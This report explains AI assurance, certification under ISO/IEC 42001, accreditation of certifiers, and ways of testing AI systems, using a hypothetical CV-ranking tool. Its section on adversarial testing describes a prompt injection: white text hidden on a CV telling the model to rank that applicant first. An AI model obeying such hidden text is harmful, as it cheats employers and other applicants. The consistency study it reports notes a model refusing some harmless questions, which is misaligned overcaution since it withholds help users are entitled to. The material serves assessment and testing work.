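# AI assurance and AI certification: what they mean, what evidence they rest on, and where schemes stand in 2026

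## What AI assurance means and who provides it

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and telling other people how far they can trust it. Certification is a form of assurance in which an independent body attests in writing that something meets stated requirements. The people who want assurance (employers, patients, regulators, insurers) mostly rely on systems they did not build and cannot inspect for themselves.

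The three verbs in that definition come from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for newcomers that traces the term back to accountancy. To measure is to gather data on how a system performs in different contexts, along with documents about its design and management. To evaluate is to judge its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard. Communication can take the form of an internal dashboard, a public report or, in the longer term, a certificate. The non-profit Partnership on AI uses the same wording in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. However, Professor Lukasz Szpruch says in *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, that no fixed definition exists yet. In his own broad description, an assessor uses evidence to judge an AI system against its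 "declared objectives", which need to be written down, and against whatever the law, ethics and technical practice require of it.

### The parts of an assurance statement

Suppose a software company ("the vendor") sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs, and advertises it as fair to women. An outsider can check that statement only once someone has specified a subject, a claim, criteria, evidence and a form of conclusion. The accountants' rules for this kind of work, which in Britain are the Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), have an equivalent for each in more formal language.

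The subject might be version 4 of the tool, as employers use it to fill sales jobs. The claim might be that this version shortlisted women in 2025 at a rate at least nine-tenths of the rate for men. The criteria are the written rules for checking the claim: which applicants count, what "shortlisted" means, how to calculate the rates and what ratio is good enough. The evidence could include ranking logs, results on test CVs, design documents and interviews with the engineers. The conclusion is the assessor's written judgement on whether the evidence supports the claim under those criteria.

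Most of the difficulty in assurance lies in the criteria. The Financial Reporting Council gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both could do their work properly and reach different results about the same company. For a bias audit, the UK government lists questions that standards have to settle: what "bias" means, how to measure it, and how much of it is acceptable. It says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) starts from the premise that audits for compliance and assurance had almost no agreed practices or standards. It describes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing, and derives criteria for the bias audits of hiring algorithms that New York City requires under its Local Law 144.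 A vendor can pass an honest audit by picking a lax criterion, so the conclusion tells readers little unless they also check the criteria.

### Four certificates for one tool

"Certified AI" is an ambiguous phrase because certifiers can certify very different things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the international vocabulary for this field, includes products, processes, people and organisations among the things that can be assessed. (ISO and IEC are the two bodies that run most worldwide standard-setting.) At least four different certificates could relate to the CV-ranking tool.

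| Object of the certificate | Question for the certifier | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's management system | Does the vendor control its AI work through suitable policies, roles, records and reviews? | Whether this particular tool ranks people fairly |
| The tool | Did this version meet the stated requirements under the stated conditions? | How a later version behaves, or this one in another use |
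| The development process | Did the team take the required steps in building the tool? | Whether those steps produced a good tool |
| The auditor's competence | Does this person or firm have the skills to assess such tools? | Whether anyone competent has assessed this one |

A management-system certificate would typically rest on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A vendor can keep excellent records of a mediocre product, so the certificate doesn't show that the tool's rankings are good, though an employer who sees it on the vendor's website may well read it that way. A small team with no paperwork can also build a tool that tests well and then break it in the next update because nobody had the job of checking. Some frameworks try to assess both the process and the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a "maturity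 matrix", a scoring guide that assessors use to rate the process of designing, developing and deploying a system as well as the quality of the outcomes. It also includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life and interview questions to check whether those people did their part.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three ways to check the quality of AI assurance itself: certifying individual professionals, giving a quality mark to methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole assurance firms. It chose to start with individuals, judged the market too immature for the other two, and left the certification of AI products out of the exercise. The government noted that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by the national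 accreditation body had issued any of them. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a British consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, is due to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance practitioners in its first year. Until such a framework exists, certificates of an auditor's competence will lack agreed criteria, as the CV tool's fairness claim did at the outset.

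### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own tool. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the tool, such as an employer testing it before buying. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the vendor and has no user interest. The category depends on control and interest, so an internal audit is still first-party if the vendor hires a consultant to carry it out. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers among the organisations with a user interest, so a government inspection can be second-party under these definitions.

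Each kind of assessor has a weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies assessing themselves have inside access but also a conflict of interest, because they want to ship the product on time. Third parties are more credible but often don't have enough access. An employer is somewhere in between, because it has good reason to care whether the CV tool works but usually can't see how the vendor built it.

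*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, sorts commercial suppliers into specialist assurance companies, AI developers, diversified firms and businesses that use AI and have built up assurance in-house. They sell technical tools for assessing systems, as well as consulting, advice and training. An accountant would object to counting the second group of services as assurance, because the Financial Reporting Council expressly separates consulting, done for the client's own benefit, from assurance, which exists to raise other people's confidence. The UK government's own example combines the two. A third-party auditor examines a company's tool for sifting job candidates and finds that the model favours applicants from a certain area, which matters because home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then helps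 the developers fix the problem. If the same auditor later assesses the repaired tool, it will be judging its own repairs. Accountants call this a self-review threat and have rules for handling it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that AI assurance was still fragmented and largely ad hoc.

The conventional reason to trust a third-party certifier is that it has itself been assessed against published standards. Standard-writers such as ISO and IEC publish requirements for both the firm seeking a certificate and the certifier. An accreditation body, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), assesses certifiers and formally recognises those it finds competent, impartial and consistent. An accredited certifier then audits the vendor and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which the vendor shows to employers. Certifiers of AI management systems got their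 own standard only in July 2025, when ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against it.

Accreditation covers only what the underlying standards cover. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* warns that people sometimes take ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard covering all AI audits, when it applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. An employer can therefore trace the vendor's management system certificate up through UKAS and still have no accredited opinion about how the tool ranks CVs.

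### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

People use "testing" and "audit" almost interchangeably, which causes confusion. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Running 10,000 made-up CVs through a CV-screening tool and recording how often it shortlists women is a test. It measures the shortlisting rate but doesn't determine whether that rate is acceptable. In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information and objectively evaluates how far the object meets requirements fixed in advance. That information can include test results, records and interviews.

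Certification is a third party's statement of conformity, issued only after someone has reviewed the findings and decided that they demonstrate conformity. If the vendor issues the statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is also a third-party statement, but it applies to the certifier or laboratory, so strictly nobody can "accredit" a CV-ranking tool. All of these are forms of conformity assessment, which means showing whether something fulfils stated requirements. Buyers tend to miss ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

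Usage is looser outside the standards world. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the broad term, "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. In their usage, an audit combines verification and evaluation. In ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), accounting practitioners advise keeping the word "audit" for financial statements, since it creates expectations that other assurance work may not meet. That advice probably comes too late for AI, where "bias audit" is already in common use.

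### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountancy has also supplied a way of saying how sure the assessor is. Suppose the vendor publishes its figures on the shortlisting of women and men, and hires an independent practitioner to report on them. Under the Financial Reporting Council's standard the practitioner can offer two grades of confidence. A reasonable assurance report would contain a sentence like this:

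> In our opinion, the vendor's statement that version 4 shortlisted women at no less than nine-tenths of the rate for men in 2025 is fairly stated in all material respects.

Limited assurance produces a double negative:

> Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the vendor's statement about version 4 is materially wrong.

The two conclusions are worded differently because reasonable assurance requires more work. For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the engineers, look over quarterly totals and ask about any odd jumps. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would typically also draw larger samples, recalculate rates from the raw logs, test the vendor's controls over those logs and seek confirmation from employers. The extra work reduces the chance of giving a clean conclusion on figures that are materially wrong. The standard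 divides this risk into the figures' susceptibility to error, the chance that the vendor's internal checks miss an error, and the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss it too. The practitioner directly influences only the last of these.

Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above a level that would increase readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount to just below reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise the work behind it. Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other, so doing more work cannot make up for them. A practitioner who finds a problem may approve the statement "except for" a particular matter, reject it, or decline to give a view for lack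 of evidence.

Both sample sentences are about the vendor's statement, not whether the tool is fair. In the ICAEW article, Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global similarly says that a reasonable assurance opinion on environmental reporting does not mean a company is "incredibly green", only that what it reported was reported appropriately. A vendor could accurately publish dismal shortlisting rates and get a clean opinion on them.

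Accountants already apply these rules to AI. Germany's auditing standard for AI systems, IDW PS 861 of March 2023, builds on the international version of the same rules, according to *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861*, a guide from the consultancy Rödl. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies building the most capable models. The ISO/IEC definition of certification has no grades of confidence, so two certificates that look alike may rest on very different amounts of work.

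### What AI does to the inherited methods

The grades of assurance come from financial audit, and the vocabulary of testing and certification comes from product safety and trade. ISO/IEC trace their core terms to a small set of definitions written for certifying traditional manufactured goods. Both traditions suit things that have a known purpose and stay roughly the same between the inspection and the moment someone relies on it, such as a kettle or the accounts for a year that has ended.

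One reason the CV-ranking tool fits less well is that reading its code may not reveal how it ranks. A machine learning system learns the patterns that drive its output from data, so it can favour one postcode without a programmer having written a rule to do so. In the UK government's candidate-sifting example, the auditor found the pattern by measuring outcomes. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. For example, a set of invented CVs may be tidier than real ones, or may leave out the career gaps and foreign degrees that the tool handles badly in use.

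Open-ended use makes this harder. According to the same paper, it is difficult to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and there is little agreement on the key risks. An assessor can at least write down what a CV-ranking tool is for, though an employer may still use a tool tested on sales jobs to rank applicants for nursing posts. If the employer instead pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, the assessor may have no specification for ranking applicants to test the chatbot against.

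An AI system can change after it has been assessed. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem: the Financial Reporting Council notes that a finding about a company's internal controls may not hold for later periods, because conditions change and compliance slips. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks if the model is adjusted, the surrounding software changes or users behave differently. Certifiers repeat the assessment to keep a certificate valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. But if the vendor replaces the model behind its CV-ranking tool the week after a surveillance visit, employers may rely until the next visit on a certificate for a system that is no longer in use.

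## Evidence from records and interviews: auditing how an organisation manages AI

An auditor who examines the vendor's management system can find out who has to approve a new model, what test results that person must see first, and whether the vendor followed its own procedure the last few times. The auditor works mostly from documents, logs and interviews with staff, and can't know how next month's model will rank people. Auditors usually apply the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

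### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The work starts with the organisation's circumstances, according to Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), a set of instructions for certifiers from Italy's national accreditation body. The organisation lists who has a stake in its AI, both inside and outside the organisation, and what they need from it. For the CV vendor, these would include employers, job applicants and its own engineers. Senior managers adopt an AI policy with objectives, then allocate staff, responsibilities and training. Staff assess the risks and plan how to deal with them. Monitoring, internal audits and management reviews follow, and the organisation uses the problems they reveal in its next round of planning. A company that already holds a certificate for quality or information security will recognise nearly all of this, because ISO gives its management-system standards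 a common structure.

The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment, which considers how its system could affect individuals, groups and society throughout the system's life. For the CV tool, the assessment must consider the effect on a qualified applicant whom the tool ranks last, while a conventional risk register might list lawsuits and lost customers.

Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are specific measures for handling risks. There are 38, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by a consultancy that sells checks on companies' AI claims. They include recording where data came from, giving staff a way to report concerns, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all. It works out which measures its own risks require, compares them with Annex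 A in case it has missed something, and adds others if it needs them. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it uses and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one.

Suppose the CV vendor buys its model from another company and excludes controls on training data, saying it does no training. An auditor would reject that reason if an engineer revealed that the team further trains the model on customers' old CVs. Companies get little free help with deciding which controls to exclude. The US standards agency NIST publishes a table that maps its own AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001, but Tesseract Academy found that none of the table's 281 references is to an Annex A control.

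Annex A sets no pass mark for accuracy or fairness. Its control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define and document its own tests and the criteria for using them. One vendor could accept a women-to-men shortlisting ratio of 0.7 while another requires 0.9, and both could conform to the standard.

### From application to certificate

The vendor first decides what to put forward for certification. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" can be a single department, so a certificate might cover the vendor's research team but not the people who adapt the tool for each employer. The consortium adds that a new company that isn't fully operating yet may qualify if it can show that it has suitable procedures and governance. An auditor would have few past decisions to check at such a company.

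The certifier then estimates how long the audit will take, starting from the number of people whose work affects the AI. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the American certifier Sensiba, gives the official figures. A vendor with 30 people who design, build and deploy the CV tool would need about 8.5 auditor days. An employer with 30 people who only use AI would need 6, and a producer with 150 people would need 13. Contractors and part-timers count in proportion to their hours. The starting figure doesn't depend on how many applicants the tool ranks.

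Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the vendor intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without this material, the audit must wait until the vendor arranges access. Auditors may see the code and data, but they aren't required to examine either in every audit.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews, and judges whether the vendor is ready for the main audit. In the second, the auditor checks whether people follow the documented procedures. For the CV tool, the auditor might pick three model updates from the past year's release log and ask for the test results and approval of each. An approval dated after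 the release would be a bad sign. The auditor might also ask an engineer what happens if the shortlisting rate for women drops and compare the answer with the written procedure, or follow one applicant's complaint from arrival to resolution. The auditor checks only a sample, so a clean result for three updates leaves some doubt about the rest.

Where the evidence contradicts a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. One missing approval among otherwise good records would probably be minor, while a failure to ever assess the tool's impact on applicants would be major. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, the certifier must verify that the vendor has corrected a major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier need only accept the vendor's plan to correct it. If six months pass without verification of a major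 correction, the certifier must repeat the main audit. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, has published its certificate. The on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the certifier made its decision on 9 April, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. The certificate covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, and in consulting and internal processes. It refers to version 2 of the company's statement of applicability, but that reference doesn't show which controls the company excluded, so a buyer would have to ask for the statement itself. The certificate also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

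In yearly surveillance audits, the auditor checks whether the company has dealt with earlier nonconformities and looks at any new activities. According to *The Three Year Certification Cycle*, a guide by the certifier Amtivo, certificates last three years if surveillance goes well, and the renewal audit is about as detailed as the original main audit.

### Rules for the certifiers

Certifiers could sell certificates for about nineteen months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers themselves. BSI, Britain's national standards body, said it wanted such a standard because there were too few qualified auditors and because AI developers were themselves providing many of the assurance services on sale in Britain, which raised doubts about independence (National Technology News, *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*). BSI is also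 a large certifier, so it benefits from rules that keep casual competitors out.

To address the self-review threat, ISO (2025) bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out these clients' internal audits, even if they call the work an "inspection" or "assessment". During an audit they may point out that something could be better, but they may not recommend a specific solution. They may not outsource the certification work to another firm.

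Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. Each must also have completed at least 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience auditing management systems. The audit team as a whole must know every Annex A control and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

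One year of AI experience is not much for someone who has to judge a data scientist's account of bias testing, although certifiers can bring in technical experts. Audit team leaders normally need experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits will do instead. Some exception like this was probably unavoidable, because so few people had audited an AI management system.

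National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these rules and can be more demanding. Accredia expects an auditor's AI experience to be continuous and to cover current techniques, and expects certifiers to confirm with tests or mock audits that training worked. Accredia's assessors spend a day on the certifier's documents and two to four days at its offices, depending on which accreditations the certifier already holds. They also accompany the certifier's auditors on a real audit. After that, they visit the certifier's offices at least once a year, and may come more often if it issues many certificates or attracts complaints.

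### Accredited certifiers and their "firsts"

Several certifiers advertise that they were "first", and most of these claims are compatible because they refer to different accreditation bodies. ANAB, an American body, opened its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that ANAB's first accreditation went to the Florida firm Schellman, and Tesseract Academy dates the decision to 24 September 2024. The Dutch body RvA accredited BSI in December 2024. On 17 November 2025, BSI announced that it was the first certification body "in the world" accredited by UKAS (BSI, 2025). UKAS confirms that BSI was its first, but Schellman had by then held ANAB accreditation for more than a year. In March 2026, BSI gained ANAB accreditation too and became the first certifier to hold all three (BSI, 2026).

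BSI's own announcement shows that UKAS accredited it in November, not in January 2026 as some accounts state, including an article by CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The January date probably comes from a trade association's reprint, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), which appeared on 27 January.

More certifiers have been accredited since then. ANAB has also accredited A-LIGN, SGS (2025) and DEKRA (2025), and RvA has accredited DNV. After BSI, UKAS accredited LRQA and ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026). In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing UKAS's pilot, with twelve more behind them. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS still accepts applications. In Italy, CSQA issued the country's first certificate under Accredia's accreditation, and Accredia's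 *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026) records that ACM CERT joined the scheme on 28 January. JASANZ, the joint body for Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four certifiers by September 2026 (Lagonsin, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, 2026).

An older certificate may predate the certifier's accreditation. A-LIGN certified the video company Synthesia in September 2024, before ANAB had accredited A-LIGN for this work. After receiving accreditation, A-LIGN announced that Synthesia would now have accredited certification. Tesseract Academy sensibly advises buyers to ask when the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, since accreditation for other standards doesn't carry over. It also searched UKAS's public register in August 2026 and found no mention of the standard, nine months after BSI's announcement.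 UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* directs readers to a category page for the list of accredited certifiers. A buyer who finds nothing there can ask the certifier for the document that sets out its accreditation.

There appears to be no official count of organisations that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives figures for 16 standards, including a specialised oil and gas standard with only 26 certificates, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. The figures come from IAF CertSearch, a global database to which certifiers are supposed to upload their certificates (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). Germany's accreditation body does not enforce that rule (DAkkS, *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*), so even a count from the database would be incomplete.

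Individual auditors can now also obtain accredited certificates, which the UK government found to be missing in 2025. On 18 August 2026 UKAS extended its accreditation of PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, to cover its schemes for people who lead an organisation's introduction of ISO/IEC 42001 or lead audits against it. PECB describes itself as the first body that UKAS has accredited to certify people "implementing and auditing AI systems", but both schemes concern management systems. A rival, TRECCERT, is accredited by ANAB for two equivalent certificates and claims that its scheme was the first of its kind accredited by any national body, which is true only if ANAB acted before UKAS. Candidates can take TRECCERT's whole programme online for a standard price of €699. Neither company's certificates replace the years of work experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors.

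### The Canadian pilot

Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, began testing the approach before ISO/IEC 42001 was final. Sartoretto describes the two-track trial in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. Assessors audited an organisation's management system against the draft standard in one track and reviewed particular AI products and services under product certification rules in the other. The council wanted to see how documented controls related to evidence about the product.

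The pilot showed that organisations need to keep an inventory of their AI systems, record where their data came from, manage the risks of models they rent from other companies, and control changes. All four would matter to a CV vendor that relies on another company's model. If the supplier updates that model without notice, the vendor's own approval procedure may never start.

The council's main lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. For higher-risk uses, the council recommends adding a scheme for the sector or application, with criteria that auditors can test and rules for how much to sample. Forestry and food safety already work this way. Without such a scheme, two competent auditors may read the same general requirement differently. One might accept an annual bias check on the CV tool while the other expects a check after every update, a difference that a hiring scheme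 could settle by specifying how often to check.

The council accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and then began moving the firm to the final version. Jose Costa of MHM warned customers against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms. Costa has a commercial interest in saying so, but is right that nobody has independently checked those firms' competence or impartiality.

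### Trying out an interview-based assessment

Outsiders can rarely study how such audits work, because most organisations keep their assessment methods private. In January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published their method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, along with the results of trying it on two real systems. They gather evidence in much the same way as ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, though they do not audit against that standard.

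The assessor interviews people in six roles, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities. The questions cover a system's life from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and scores each topic twice on a four-point scale, once for the process and once for the outcome. One topic is whether a tool fits the organisation's existing work. A team gets the lowest process score if it never considered how staff do the task today, and the highest if it considered this and got agreement for any changes. In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

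Two members of the research team ran the trials. They interviewed four employees at a large private company about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already shut down. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

The interviews revealed problems that project documents could easily omit. A manager said that the tagging project grew out of the company's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. A designer on the same project spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, one intended user wanted information about the tool's effects on people and had no way to get it. But three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one participant found it hard to answer questions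 about stages long past, so an assessor also needs records written at the time.

Six practitioners then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method. Most thought it was complete, and they expected experienced assessors to find it usable. Three thought that errors could arise, for example from differences in assessors' skills or judgement. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

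These are early results from researchers testing their own method, with funding from NIST and a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or project documents from either system. They showed that interviews can expose bad management decisions, but they did not test the half of the method that is supposed to measure results. They say that proving the method works would require following organisations for several years to see whether their systems improved.

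### Good process and good results

A careful audit of the CV-screening vendor can give an employer reasonable evidence that a named person is responsible for the tool, that staff review its risks on schedule and that complaints reach someone who can act on them. It can't establish that the current model ranks applicants well or safely, because the auditor doesn't have to test the model and the vendor sets its own pass mark.

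CEPA makes the same distinction about the large AI companies that hold certificates, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Their certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is unbiased. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't establish compliance with EU law. A separate European standard, EN 18286, covers the quality-management duties of companies that supply high-risk AI.

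Defenders of management-system audits reply that a sound approval procedure applies to every version of the CV tool, while a test result may no longer hold after the next update. Sartoretto argues that such procedures support consistent results over time. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia told CEPA that rigid rules like the EU's struggle to keep up with AI, and that standards had given his company a structure for managing its risks. Synthesia is certified, so it has an interest in defending the standards, but the argument is a good one for any company that changes its models every few weeks.

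This kind of audit depends on the procedure including a decent test. The AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it or replaces the underlying technology. An auditor can confirm that the vendor retested its CV tool after changing the model, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the retest was good enough.

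## Evidence from tests and proofs of the system itself

Someone has to run the current version of the CV tool to learn how it ranks people. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the checks that could show compliance with the Act into controls, such as the approval procedures and logs that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at, and tests of how the system behaves.

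### The main kinds of test

The most basic test measures accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples the developers kept out of training. The vendor might set aside 5,000 past applications that experienced recruiters have judged, and count how often the tool agrees with the recruiters. The examples have to be new to the model because a model can memorise its training data and score well on it without learning anything useful about applicants.

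A tool can work well on average but badly for one group, so assessors also compare error rates between groups. They need to compare each kind of error separately, because a tool could be right about 90% of women and 90% of men, yet its mistakes could be rejecting qualified women and shortlisting unqualified men. New York City's bias audits compare shortlisting rates instead, which is easier because nobody has to decide who was qualified.

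In a robustness test, the assessor changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the file format or the applicant's name, and checks whether the ranking changes. Buscemi and colleagues also list stress tests, which use extreme inputs or heavy loads, and chaos engineering, in which engineers break a component on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. A calibration test compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If the tool gives 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of being suitable, about 800 should turn out to be suitable.

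Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a search for inputs that make the system fail. People can do it by hand or use other models to generate thousands of attacks. For example, a red-teamer might hide white text on a CV's white background, instructing the model to rank that applicant first. Security testers also attack the software around the model, such as by trying to read other applicants' files or alter the ranking logs. These searches find examples of failure but don't measure how often the system fails. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the system may still have weaknesses even if testers find none with the time and access they had.

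Assessors could test some things they tend to check on paper. Buscemi and colleagues list seven ways to check human oversight and classify all seven as controls. One is to confirm that an operator can take over from the system at any time. An assessor could go further by planting absurd rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch, since the ability to take over is of little use if nobody uses it.

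### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an assessor runs 300 CVs through the tool and finds no serious failures, such as a well-qualified applicant at the bottom of the list. A tool that failed on 1% of CVs would have a 4.9% chance of producing 300 clean results (0.99^300). Statisticians would therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

For *n* trials, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is very close to 3/*n*.

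| Clean trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tool that ranks two million CVs a year would fail 200 people annually. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials the assessor needs to support the same claim to about 47,000 in total. If the vendor fixes the fault and tries again, the count restarts at zero because the earlier results came from a different version.

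The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. Usually neither is true. An assessor might reach 300 trials by running 30 CVs ten times each. If the tool gives the same answer each time it sees a CV, the assessor has only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%. In another test, the 300 CVs may come from different people, of whom only 15 are over 60. Zero failures among those 15 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% among older applicants. And if the assessor invented CVs that are tidier than real ones, the bound doesn't apply to real applicants.

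### Accuracy and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured performance depends on whether it has to be right once or every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 simple questions in 136 families of four, with the questions in each family differing only in details such as names, layout or colours. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it were asked each of the four questions in a family four times.

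The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required every answer to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in accuracy became large on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

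The results also show that repeated trials aren't independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it failed nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. An assessor with a limited budget therefore learns more from testing a new CV than from rerunning an old one.

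Asking close variants of a question was more informative than repeating the same question. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in most of the families where the leading models failed, they failed on a single question. But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while rarely failing the other three. If a vendor uses a second model to check the first, both may miss the same cases.

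The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Four people attempted the original question in each family, and 91% of their answers were right. The best models therefore did better than a typical person on a single try, but the researchers didn't give people the 16-answer test.

An assessor also has to record the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned before answering, its score on the strict measure fell from 68% to 35%. A vendor could test its tool at the highest setting, then sell it at a lower, cheaper one under the same model name.

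### What a test really measures

A test can measure less than its name suggests. If the vendor measures the CV tool's "accuracy" by its agreement with past recruiters, a tool that reproduces their prejudices will score well. The assessor could use later job performance instead, but employers have that information only for the people they hired, so nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done.

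Scores also lose their meaning if test questions leak into a model's training data, because the model may then reproduce memorized answers. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, published 112 of them and kept the other 432 private, but outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes. An assessor of the CV tool must also decide whether to keep test material private. If the vendor sees the test CVs, its engineers can tune the next version to them, perhaps unintentionally.

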